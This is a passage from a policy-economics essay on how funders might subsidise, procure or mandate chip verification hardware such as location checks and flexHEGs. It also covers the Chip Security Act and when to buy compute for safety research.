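Kalish and Lilien's result about prices is more useful here than their result about subsidies. Without word of mouth, the price the customer pays should stay constant, so the subsidy should fall by as much as the cost does. This case is the relevant one because data-centre owners are unlikely to buy security modules just because other owners have them. A constant price also removes most of the buyer's reason to wait. If a module costs $2,000 and gets 30% cheaper each year, a funder could hold the buyer's price at $900 by paying $1,100 this year, $500 next year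 and $80 the year after. In the following year the market price would drop below $900, so buyers could save money by waiting until then, but a chip with five years left today would have only two.

A model by Kremer and Willis (2016), which Langer and Lemoine compare with their own, has no price discrimination. It assumes that every buyer values the technology equally, and that the funder differs from the buyers only in counting the benefits to others. The funder therefore cannot save money by first offering a smaller subsidy to the keenest buyers. The benefits that spill over to later adopters act like a learning effect, which favours paying more at the start.

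Researchers disagree most sharply about the California programme itself. In *Learning-by-Doing and the Optimal Solar Policy in California*, van Benthem, Gillingham and Sweeney (2007) calculated an optimal subsidy that falls from $3.23 a watt in 2006 to $0.78 in 2016. They compared this with California's plan, which went from $3.10 to $1.35 including a state tax credit, and concluded that the plan was close to ideal.

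Their result depends on learning. They assume that installation costs (everything except the panel itself) fall by 10% each time installations in California double, and that no installer can keep that benefit to itself. For existing homes, they estimate that customers gain $1.7 billion from learning, while the environmental gain is only $0.2 billion and the subsidy costs $0.6 billion. With a learning rate much below 5%, the best subsidy is very small.

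But learning can't be the whole explanation, because Langer and Lemoine's path stayed nearly flat even when Californian purchases caused all of the cost decline. Part of the difference comes from how the studies count money. Van Benthem and colleagues count each subsidy dollar as both a cost to taxpayers and a gain to the household, so a dollar paid to someone who would have bought anyway costs society nothing, and their funder has no reason to start low. They also count customers' savings decades after the programme, whereas Langer and Lemoine's funder stops counting when the programme ends.

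Later evidence weakens the learning argument. In *Learning-by-Doing in Solar Photovoltaic Installations*, Bollinger and Gillingham (2023) found that learning cut non-hardware costs by only around 12 cents a watt, while the whole cost of a system fell by about $5 a watt during the programme. They also found that little of the learning spread between firms. This is a notable retreat for Gillingham, who co-wrote the earlier paper. They still found that the programme's environmental benefits and gains to consumers together exceeded its cost, but thought the programme hard to justify on grounds of economic efficiency alone.

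*Roles of diffusion patterns, technological progress, and environmental benefits in determining optimal renewable subsidies*, by Tibebu, Hittinger and colleagues, applies one model to rooftop solar and wind farms. The best subsidy for rooftop solar starts at $25 per megawatt-hour and falls to zero over 16 years, while the best subsidy for wind farms stays between $34 and $38 for 30 years. The model assumes that buyers consider only the current return, and that the funder counts the benefit of lower emissions minus the money spent.

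The solar subsidy falls because it is justified mostly by learning, and the need for support disappears as costs come down. When Tibebu and colleagues removed learning from their model, subsidising solar was no longer worthwhile in 9 of 13 regions. Subsidising wind was worthwhile in all 13, because each turbine prevents enough pollution to outweigh the subsidy's cost and wind developers respond more strongly to money than homeowners do.

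Without learning, the best subsidy in their model follows a simple rule:

subsidy = public benefit of one unit - 1/a

Here a is the proportional rise in sales from one more dollar of subsidy. Raising the subsidy by a dollar costs an extra dollar for each existing buyer, but it also brings in new buyers, each of whom adds the public benefit minus the subsidy. The rule sets the subsidy where the extra cost equals the gain from new buyers. If neither the benefit nor the buyers' response changes, the subsidy should stay flat as long as anyone is buying.

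### What changes for verification hardware

Langer and Lemoine study solar panels, which each household buys once, and contrast them with mosquito nets, which families have to replace. A retrofit on an existing chip is like the solar panel, but hardware built into new chips is more like the nets, because a cloud company buys new chips every year.

Repeat purchases remove most of the saving from a rising subsidy. Suppose two companies each buy 50 chips a year, and one needs $100 per chip to accept the hardware while the other needs $400. If a funder offers $100 this year and $400 next year, the first company will also receive $400 for each chip it buys next year. The funder will then pay $40,000 next year, instead of the $20,000 it would pay if only the second company bought chips.

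Tibebu and colleagues' rule fits built-in hardware better because it treats each year's sales separately. It needs a value for a, which nobody has measured for verification hardware. Wind developers are probably the nearest substitute, because they are also commercial buyers who make large purchases. Tibebu and colleagues' estimates for wind imply that a subsidy worth 10% of the cost raises yearly installations by about 15–23%. If module buyers responded in the same way, 1/a would be about $480–740 for a $1,000 module.

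Suppose an agreement starts in January 2032, chips last five years, and a year of checking is worth $300 per chip once the agreement is in force. The amount of useful checking a chip provides will depend on when it is sold.

| Chip sold in January | Years of useful checking | Public benefit | Best subsidy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 1 | $300 | None |
| 2029 | 2 | $600 | $0–120 |
| 2030 | 3 | $900 | $160–420 |
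| 2031 | 4 | $1,200 | $460–720 |
| 2032 | 5 | $1,500 | $760–1,020 |

The subsidy rises here because chips sold closer to the agreement spend more of their lives under it, not because of price discrimination. If the rule is already in force, as export rules are, every chip gives five useful years and the best subsidy is flat at $760–1,020. At the top of that range, buyers would get the modules free. If the agreement has only a 50% chance of happening, the benefits halve and the funder should pay at most about $120 for a chip sold in 2031.

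These numbers depend on the borrowed response rate. Cloud companies may respond much less to a partial subsidy, because a verification module earns its owner almost nothing, while a wind farm earns money. The rule also adds up benefits chip by chip, which is wrong for an agreement that needs 95% coverage. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, that agreement would need the hardware in practically every chip sold from about September 2028. From then on, the funder would have to offer enough to persuade the most reluctant buyer, and a legal requirement would be much cheaper.

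Price discrimination would probably save less on verification hardware than on solar panels. If developers would tolerate an extra 1–2%, as Petrie and Aarne guess, buyers would need subsidies of between $480 and $740 to accept a $1,000 module on a $26,000 chip. If needs were spread evenly over that range, paying each buyer exactly the right amount would cost $610 on average, 18% less than paying everyone $740, compared with a 38% saving in the 100-buyer example. The saving would be larger if some cloud companies could charge security-conscious customers more for verified computing, because those companies would need much smaller subsidies.

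The 100-buyer example applies most directly to retrofits, because owners can put off the purchase. If costs are falling and a rule is in force, the subsidy should start high and fall. If the rule is still some years away, the funder should pay for testing but wait to fund bulk purchases. Waiting too long is risky, because factories need time to fill orders and an agreement can't start until the orders are filled.

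### Few buyers and fewer sellers

Five companies own 71% of AI computing power, so a funder can negotiate with each and offer them different amounts.

In the 100-buyer example with a constant cost, separate deals with each company could equip everyone this year for $25,000. That costs the same as the rising path with short-sighted buyers and is a year faster. But it works only if the funder can tell who needs $100 and who needs $400, and companies that need only $100 have an incentive to claim they need $400. A funder could get some evidence of what each company needs from what it already spends on security hardware or charges for confidential computing.

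A coverage target makes negotiation harder. If the programme has to reach 95% of computing power, any company with more than 5% can block it, and the five largest average about 14%. Each of them can hold out until the deadline and then ask for nearly all that the agreement is worth to the funder. In Langer and Lemoine's model, a fixed budget leads to nearly the same path as a fixed target, but with a handful of buyers the budget is safer, because a company that knows the money will run out has a reason to sign before its competitors do.

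The seller can also take part of the subsidy by raising the price. Langer and Lemoine assume that the full amount reaches the buyer, which matches other evidence on solar panels in California. But Sadana and Zaccour report that Spanish car makers raised prices by €600 on average after the government announced payments for scrapping old cars. In Germany, buyers who received a similar payment were charged slightly more than buyers who didn't qualify.

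Sadana and Zaccour model this as a game between a government that wants to reach a sales target cheaply and one firm that wants to maximise its profit. The firm can change its price at any time, while the government can change the subsidy only on set dates and pays a fixed cost for each change. Set dates are more realistic than a subsidy that changes a little every day, and the fixed cost is another reason to keep the subsidy flat when the ideal subsidy would rise or fall only slowly.

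Wang and Bose (2025), in *Pricing Problems in Adoption of New Technologies*, study a similar game in which the government sets a rebate and a monopolist then chooses its price. They prove that, in a single period, the best rebate shrinks as buyers become more willing to adopt. Their simulations over several periods show the same pattern, with smaller rebates for longer programmes. The model includes the seller's response but not buyers' foresight, because buyers consider only the current price and never wait for a lower one. When they fitted the model to Californian solar records, it first underestimated and then overestimated adoption.

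The result still suggests a reason to cut a verification subsidy over time. If export rules, insurers or customers make cloud companies more willing to accept the hardware, each dollar of rebate changes fewer decisions, and a dominant chipmaker can more easily capture the rebate by raising its price. If only one chipmaker can supply a guarantee processor, the funder should therefore negotiate the feature's price together with the subsidy.

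## Matching the form of support to the stage of the hardware

A funder can negotiate the price of a guarantee processor only once somebody can make one. Until then, there are no units to buy, so a per-unit rebate pays for nothing. The usual choice at that stage is push funding, which pays for development in advance. Pull funding pays for results or for units delivered. Verification hardware probably needs both, because its products are at very different stages of readiness. Nobody has built a flexHEG, while Nvidia gives away its location software and Congress may soon require something similar for chips sold abroad.

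### Before there is a prototype

Suppose IFP's three-year, $30 million programme has an even chance of producing a working prototype (the odds are invented). With push funding, the funder pays $30 million and half the time gets nothing. With pull funding, a firm spends its own money and collects a reward only if it succeeds, so the reward has to be at least $60 million for the firm to break even on average. If the firm also wants a 15% yearly return on money it spends three years before the reward arrives, the reward has to be about $91 million. The funder then pays $46 million on average, or $42 million in today's money when discounted at 3% a year.

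Push funding is therefore about $12 million cheaper here, provided the funder can pick a competent team and check that it does the work. A funder who can't may do better to pay the extra $12 million or so, because a firm that privately thinks its design is hopeless will not risk its own money on it.

IFP recommends public push funding because, it argues, no company in the industry has the skills, resources and incentives to build the hardware alone, especially in time for the data centres of the next few years. The money could fund a programme modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency, which would pay several teams to try competing designs. It could instead fund a focused research organisation, a single close-knit team set up to solve one technical problem, which would probably move faster. If two independent teams each had a 50% chance of success, there would be a 75% chance that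 at least one succeeded, but the funder would pay twice as much.

IFP warns against spreading the money over unconnected academic grants and wants the work done in the open so outsiders can find flaws. Openness is another reason to pay in advance, because a firm that has to publish its design can't rely on later sales to recover its investment.

Philanthropic funders have offered smaller sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) offered an estimated $1–4 million for components that would move from level 2–4 to level 6–7 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, with prototypes built and documented within 12 months. IFP's programme aims for level 5–6 in three years, so the fund wanted more progress in less time for much less money, although it was willing to pay for single components.

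The fund had two sensible practices that other funders could copy. Applicants had to say in advance what would count as finished, for instance a recorded demonstration with published schematics. The fund could also offer an extra award for finishing by an agreed date, because it was willing to pay more for speed. This adds a small pull payment to a push grant, which suits funders worried about delay.

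Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* then made $2–10 million available, with applications open until June 2025. Longview, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, prioritised mechanisms deployable within one to five years through new firmware or retrofits. It also offered to fund tamper-resistant enclosures, attempts to break existing security features, workshops, and a focused research organisation to build flexHEGs.

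It is unclear what the two rounds produced. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to make awards by the end of 2024, so its prototypes should have appeared around the end of 2025, but Ansari's survey found no working flexHEG in April 2026. The money may still have been well spent, since both rounds were also open to paper designs, single components and attempts to find weaknesses. But together they offered $3–14 million, less than half of what IFP thinks one integrated programme needs, and spread it across many kinds of project. A programme on IFP's scale that started in January 2027 would deliver its prototype at the end of 2029.

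### Promising to buy what does not exist yet

Once a prototype works, a firm must spend heavily to turn it into a factory product. Its customers will be a few cloud companies that don't much want it and a funder who does. After the firm has spent the money, the funder can offer a price barely above the cost of making each module, and the firm will accept because the alternative is not selling at all. The firm expects this, so it never builds the factory. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) explains the advance market commitment as a solution to it.

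An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to top up its price, if it meets a set standard. It works like this:

1. Donors commit a fixed sum by contract and publish the standard.
2. A firm whose product meets the standard promises to supply a certain quantity every year for a number of years, at or below a ceiling price.
3. On the first units the firm sells, the donors pay a top-up above that price.
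4. When the firm has used up its share of the fund, it must keep supplying at the ceiling price or less.
5. If no firm meets the standard, the donors keep their money.

The main test was a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments (Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia and Norway) and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, with a target of 200 million doses a year for poorer countries. A firm that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target, could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The ceiling price was $3.50 a dose and the fund added another $3.50, so the firm received $7 a dose on about the first 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million it had to supply over ten years. GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010.

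Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that the scheme produced three vaccines. More than 150 million children received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Vaccination rates in the poorer countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner than for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such scheme.

Nobody knows how fast the vaccine would have spread without the commitment, so how much of this it caused is disputed. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and GSK and Pfizer were already far along with their new versions when the donors made their pledge. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that the money mostly rewarded two companies that were already earning billions from the vaccine elsewhere. The third maker, the Serum Institute of India, did not get World Health Organization approval until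 December 2019. The case is therefore decent evidence that a commitment can speed up the supply of a nearly finished product, but weak evidence that it can get a new one developed. Kremer, Levin and Snyder conclude that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is. The contract has to reward factory capacity when a product is almost ready, which is why the vaccine scheme tied each firm's share of the money to the quantity it promised.

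A commitment therefore seems to suit a verification module that has a working prototype, but to suit a flexHEG poorly today. Suppose a firm must spend $30 million to turn the prototype into a product and $1,000 to make each module, and cloud companies will pay $500 per module. Developing the product and making 100,000 modules costs $130 million. Buyers pay $50 million of that, so the top-up must cover the remaining $80 million, or $800 a module.

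When the fund runs out in step 4, the next module still costs $1,000 to make and buyers will still pay only $500, so the firm cannot keep selling at a price they would accept. The vaccine scheme avoided this because Gavi, the international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, kept paying for doses after the top-up ended. A funder of modules would need someone to keep paying in the same way, a law that makes owners buy at $1,000, or a halving of the unit cost. At a 20% learning rate, halving the cost takes a little over three doublings of output.

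A top-up also pays out only if someone buys the module. With a few large cloud companies as customers, a firm could meet the standard and still sell nothing. The funder could protect the firm from that risk by promising to buy a minimum number of modules outright, which it could then give away. This would cost more per module than a top-up, but a firm is more likely to believe the promise.

### What a module must do to be paid for

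The vaccine donors wrote down what they would pay for. Among other things, a vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious cases in the target region, and an independent committee decided whether it did. Verification hardware has no equivalent of the World Health Organization to approve it, so the funder would have to write the standard and find the judges. Too strict a standard attracts no firms, and too loose a one pays for modules that an owner can fool. Longview's call and IFP's design goals suggest most of what it should contain:

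- **Accuracy.** The module has to establish a specific fact. For location checks, Longview asked for an error of about 100–500 kilometres. At the speed of light, a chip must reply within 3.3 milliseconds to show that it is within 500 kilometres of a server.
- **Resistance to attack.** "Tamper-proof" is impossible to test. A rule that the module passes if no vetted team with ten modules and three months can extract a key without visible damage is something a judge can apply.
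- **Burden on the owner.** The standard should cap the loss of computing performance, and the enclosure has to work with air and liquid cooling and still let technicians repair the machine.
- **Privacy.** The verifier should learn whether the owner kept the rule and nothing else about the model or its data.
- **Repair after sale.** The maker must be able to update the firmware securely.

How hard the attackers should try to break the module depends on whom it is meant to deter. Longview Philanthropy adopts a division of owners into three kinds. Ordinary companies mostly don't try to cheat, and Longview thinks nobody needs special hardware to check them. A hostile state that doesn't mind being caught can probably defeat any module. The useful target is an owner who would cheat but fears detection, and a module doesn't have to be unbreakable to deter that owner. If the standard required modules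 to withstand a hostile state, the fund would probably go unspent.

Payment can also depend on whether the module stays in use. Suppose a subsidy is worth $700 upfront, and the funder wants to pay $500 at installation and the rest over five yearly payments, as long as the module keeps reporting. A company that discounts future payments at 15% a year would need about $60 a year to be as well off as with the full $700 upfront. At a 3% interest rate, this would cost the funder about $773 in present value, or 10% more than paying everything at the start. That seems a fair price for being able to stop paying if the owner unplugs the module.

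### Four ways to support a product on sale

Once firms sell an approved module, the funder has more choices. In the first section's example, the module costs $1,000, and operators A, B and C value it at $300, $600 and $1,100.

| Form of support | Cost to the funder | Who installs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer rebate of $700 | $2,100 | A, B and C |
| Public procurement: government rents only checked chips | Higher prices on its own contracts | Operators that want the contracts, perhaps only on the chips that serve them |
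| Preferred access: checked customers get scarce chips first | No cash, but a scarce good | Operators for whom early chips are worth more than their loss |
| Legal requirement | Inspection and enforcement | Everyone the law reaches |

The law doesn't make the modules cheaper. A loses $700 and B loses $400, and that $1,100 is the least a funder would have had to pay to persuade them. The law moves that cost to the owners and saves the funder from paying C, who needed no subsidy. It also reaches owners who would refuse any reasonable rebate, which matters for an agreement that needs 95% coverage. But a law can only require a product that exists, it binds only people in its jurisdiction, and a philanthropic foundation cannot pass one.

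Public procurement is easy to start because governments already set conditions on what they buy. But an operator can install the hardware in one building for government work and leave its other buildings unchanged. How far procurement reaches depends on how much of the operator's business comes from the government.

Preferred access can be a surprisingly strong incentive while chips are scarce, but it loses its force when they become plentiful. A will accept the module if getting chips early is worth more than $700 per chip, which is under 3% of the price of an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in the region must join Nvidia's location programme to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. A supplier of Nvidia systems with customers in Malaysia responded as this would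 predict. Its sales chief said in Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would promise to use the software if that helped customers win approval for chips.

### Who keeps the rebate

A rebate looks like a payment to the buyer, but when one supplier dominates, much of it ends up with the supplier. Suppose 140,000 chips could each carry a module that costs $1,000 to make, and that their owners' private values are spread evenly between zero and $1,400. If many firms competed, the price would be about $1,000 and owners of 40,000 chips would buy. A single supplier makes more money by selling fewer modules at a higher price. Its best price is

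price = (highest private value + subsidy + unit cost) / 2

Without a subsidy, the supplier's most profitable price is $1,200, at which it sells 20,000 modules and earns a $4 million profit. If the funder offers a $400 rebate, the most profitable price rises to $1,400, so buyers pay $1,000 after the rebate and sales double to 40,000. Buyers keep $200 of the rebate, and the supplier takes the other $200 through its higher price. The higher price and doubled sales raise the supplier's profit from $4 million to $16 million, and the rebates cost the funder $16 million.

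The even split follows from assuming that private values are spread evenly, and it would change under other distributions. Subsidies also push prices up in practice, as when Spanish car makers raised theirs after the government announced scrappage payments.

In this example, a price of $1,000 with no rebate would also sell 40,000 modules, so the funder spends $16 million to achieve only what an agreement on price would have achieved. If the price is fixed at $1,000, a $400 rebate sells 80,000 modules and costs the funder $32 million. No supplier will agree to earn nothing, but one might accept a modest margin in return for a guaranteed order or help with development costs. A chipmaker could also recover its profit by charging more for the chip, so the agreement would have to cover the price of the chip with and without the feature.

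Capture is most likely for a guarantee processor that Nvidia builds into its own chips, and least likely for a retrofit that several small firms can build from an open design. Paying early for open development therefore has another advantage, because it gives the funder other suppliers to buy from.

### Location checking in 2026

Nvidia took about a year to turn Fleet Intelligence, its location software, from an optional product into a requirement for some customers. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported its general release in May, free to customers. Nvidia then made it a condition of partner status in Southeast Asia, and on 30 November said that all non-US neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) would have to use it.

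TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how Fleet Intelligence works. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. For Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the service can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. It can't do this for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

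Nvidia introduced its location verification requirement without a rebate. It had leverage because its chips were scarce, and it was under pressure from Congress and from a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore suspected of smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The programme is small so far. If each of the 100,000 GPUs it covers were worth four H100s, they would make up 2% of the computing power that buyers had acquired by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed penalties or enforcement procedures.

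The Chip Security Act would require such checks by law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In December 2026, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act is likely to become law, though it had not by 5 December. Leaders had not yet released the text when Eastland wrote, and Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* describes continuing disputes over the bill's provisions on Israel.

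A good guide to the likely terms is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version that the Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June. The final text may differ. If the same terms became law on 31 December 2026, the Commerce Department would face these deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report to Congress recommending mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
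| Proposed rules | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule, with the requirement in force | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms, repeated yearly for three years | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Power to require the stronger mechanisms | Up to 2 years after an assessment | End of 2030, after the first assessment |

Commerce could accept timed signals between a chip and a trusted server, periodic on-site audits, or statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. It could choose different methods for different countries and customers. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require off-switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. The text covers chips that companies export, or later move to or within a foreign country, but not chips in the United States.

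*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), whose author has no legal background, compares the committee's version of the Act with the original. The main requirement, originally due after 180 days, is now due after a year. The stronger mechanisms, originally compulsory if Commerce found them appropriate, are now optional. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler might have time to move chips back before the inspectors arrive.

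### Whether money still helps when a law is coming

A rebate for the location software would now be redundant, since the software is free and exporters will probably have to use some approved method by the end of 2027. At best, the rebate would bring some installations forward by a year, or it might give companies a reason to delay.

Epoch estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States, so the law would still leave out most of the world's stock. That gap hardly matters for smuggling, but it matters a great deal for an agreement between states, which would have to cover American data centres too. The law would also miss old chips abroad unless somebody moved them.

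The lack of independent servers would be cheap to fix. Fleet Intelligence runs on Nvidia's servers, so officials who use it rely on Nvidia to report on its own customers. A network of 500 landmark servers that Nvidia does not control might cost $6–18 million over five years, using the earlier estimates. Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms by late July 2027, so funding the network in 2028 would be too late to inform its choice. If the network had been tested before the deadline, Commerce would have better grounds for choosing timed signals over company statements.

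Spending on better hardware has a later deadline. Under Huizenga's text, the first rule may use only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, so new inventions have to wait for the yearly assessments. If IFP's three-year programme began in January 2027, its results would come too late for the first assessment at the end of 2028 but in time for those in 2030 and 2031. Without push funding, Commerce may have no stronger techniques to assess.

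Record-keeping is also cheap to fund. The Commerce Department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a list of exported chips with their locations and users. Rehman wants the list to be compulsory because treaty inspectors could use it later. A government funder could simply pay for the staff and database.

Lawmakers have also used preferred access as an incentive. The original Senate bill, published by the U.S. Congress in May 2025, presented location checks as a way to allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to friendly countries. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would recommend such changes and develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt the mechanisms. If the incentive is easier export licences, the government spends no money and chipmakers still gain from building in better checks. Paying the same chipmakers to meet a legal minimum would mostly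 add to their profits.

### The industry's objections

The industry's first objection, that tracking might not be feasible, is now weak. Nvidia's decision to impose the software on its customers is stronger evidence against it than the private assurance Congressman Bill Foster recalls. Nvidia's staff never put that assurance in writing, according to Newsroom America. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one side of a border from the other.

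Tracking a cooperative customer is much easier than catching a smuggler, who will not install the software. The check then works only if someone notices that a chip is not reporting. Huizenga's text would let Commerce require a report if a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. The failure would then be a reason for an inspection, which is about as much as software can do. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that officials who found a diverted chip under the Act could not switch it off.

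Nvidia has also argued that the problem is too small to bother with, telling reporters in October that diversion of its products was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. But US prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. At H100 prices that would be at most 96,000 chips. If China held 10% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, or about 2 million H100-equivalents, this one alleged scheme could have amounted to nearly 5% of China's total.

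The objection about trust is more serious. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that hidden controls in chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The usual reply is that software reporting a chip's location is very different from a remote off-switch. Nvidia's location software is open source, so customers can inspect it, and Huizenga's text steers Commerce away from anything that would weaken a chip's security.

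That reply is less convincing because Foster told reporters that he would propose a stricter bill next year, which would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. A foreign buyer who reads this may reasonably see location software as a first step. Funders who want verification hardware to be accepted abroad, especially in China, therefore have reason to pay for designs that foreign experts can examine, and to keep those designs as separate as possible from American export enforcement.

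Finally, buyers might turn to other suppliers, though this threat looks weak for now. The requirement would apply to every American chip designer, so none would gain customers from another, and Chinese makers cannot yet supply comparable chips in large numbers. Compliance costs are a more immediate worry, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* predicts some for Nvidia. If foreign chips catch up, Huizenga's text would let Commerce waive the requirements after 30 days' notice to Congress. Commerce would have to support the waiver with detailed figures showing that foreign chips outside the rules had become plentiful enough to defeat the rules' purpose.

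## When to buy computing time for safety research

A funder can buy computing time for safety research without waiting for a prototype or a law. Buying early adds nothing to the installed base, because an experiment uses up its chip-hours. It also teaches manufacturers very little, because a $1 million grant is tiny next to what companies spend on AI chips. Only the experiment's result lasts, so the funder has to compare how fast computing is getting cheaper with how fast the research is losing value.

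### When waiting pays

Suppose the price of a given amount of computing falls by a fraction f over the next year, money earns interest at a rate r, and research loses a fraction L of its value if it comes a year later. A dollar kept for a year buys (1 + r)/(1 - f) times as much computing as a dollar spent today, and that computing is worth 1 - L times as much per hour. Waiting pays if

(1 + r) × (1 - L) / (1 - f) > 1

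For small rates this is approximately f + r > L, so the funder should postpone only if the yearly fall in price plus interest exceeds the yearly loss in the value of the research.

At Epoch's rate for 2023 to 2025, the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by about 33% a year. With 3% interest, the break-even loss is 35% a year. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour today, $1 million gives these results:

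| Yearly loss in the value of the research | H100-hours if bought now | Same computing if bought in a year | What that is worth in today's hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 500,000 | 769,000 | 384,000 |
| 10% | 500,000 | 769,000 | 692,000 |

The 50% case might be a study of how to monitor the AI agents that companies are deploying this year, because the study will lose half its value when the next agents arrive. The 10% case might be basic research on how neural networks store information. Waiting reduces the value by 23% in the first case and increases it by 38% in the second.

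Some research loses its value all at once. If a regulator will decide in July, a result in August is nearly worthless. The funder should then buy computing time as late as possible while leaving enough time to run the experiment and repeat it if it fails. Research can also gain value with time, because experiments on the models of 2028 may reveal more about dangerous systems than experiments on today's models. L is then negative, and waiting can be better even if prices don't fall.

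The rule treats every hour as equally useful, but a small team can only use so many hours in a year. Suppose the value of a year's research grows with the square root of the hours, so doubling the hours adds only 41% to the value. The funder should then spend some money in both years. In the 50% case, the best split is about 72% of the budget now and 28% next year. In the 10% case, it is about 45% now and 55% next year, rather than the whole budget next year.

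### What happened to rents in 2026

All of this depends on f, which changed sign in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, surveys what buyers pay for H100s on one-year contracts. The middle of the range in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from about $3.05 an hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or roughly 21% a year. A funder who projected that trend would have postponed any research losing less than about 23% of its value a year. But by March 2026 the rent had risen to $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

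Rents kept rising into autumn. H100 rents rose 35% between January and late October, according to figures from the index firm Ornn Data reported by Asianet Newsable. Rents rose 160% for the H200, a version with more memory, and 120% for the newer B200. The six-year-old A100 also cost more than in January. The figures don't include prices, but if an H100 rented for $2 an hour in January, a 35% rise would bring it to $2.70. A million dollars would then have bought 500,000 hours in January and about 370,000 in late October. A funder who had kept the money in the bank at 3% could have bought about 380,000 hours in late October, 24% fewer than in January. That loss doesn't include any value the research lost through delay.

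A second index shows a similar rise in the H100's rental price. udn's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites Silicon Data's figures of just under $2 an hour at the start of the year and nearly $3 by early August. That would cut the purchase from slightly over 500,000 hours to about 340,000. The two indices differ much more on the B200, which rose only from just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 on Silicon Data's figures. Both show prices rising, but a funder shouldn't rely on a single index for the size of the increase.

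*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian article on the Ornn data, reports that H100 rents fell about 23% from their January level in the first quarter and began to climb in May. At the lowest point, the same million dollars would have bought about 650,000 hours. (The article's figure of a 54% rise for the year is probably a mix-up between the rise since January and a comparison against steady depreciation.) One-year contracts became more expensive in that quarter, so whether a short wait helped depended on the type of contract the laboratory wanted.

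Mixing price measures can create a false trend. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a price of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median posted price of $3.92 in November. Comparing that figure with Silicon Data's $2 for January would suggest that rents had nearly doubled, but much of the gap arises because Sarı's figure is a list price and Silicon Data's is a market index.

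Choosing a cheaper seller can save more than waiting a year for prices to fall. In September, IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026) found H100s advertised from $1.99 an hour at Voltage Park, a specialist provider, and at the equivalent of $12.29 at Microsoft Azure. A million dollars buys about 500,000 hours at the first price and 81,000 at the second. The cheaper offer may come with worse terms or no chips in stock, but few safety laboratories need everything a large cloud company includes. They can also rent spot capacity, which the provider may take back at any moment. Sarı found a typical spot discount of 46% for the group of chips that includes the H100. For experiments that save their progress regularly, this discount saves more than waiting a year did, even when computing was getting 33% cheaper a year.

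### Why rents rose while chips improved

In a shortage, the hourly rent for a chip can rise far above the owner's cost of providing it. Renting any chip can therefore get more expensive in the same year that new chips deliver more computing per dollar of purchase price.

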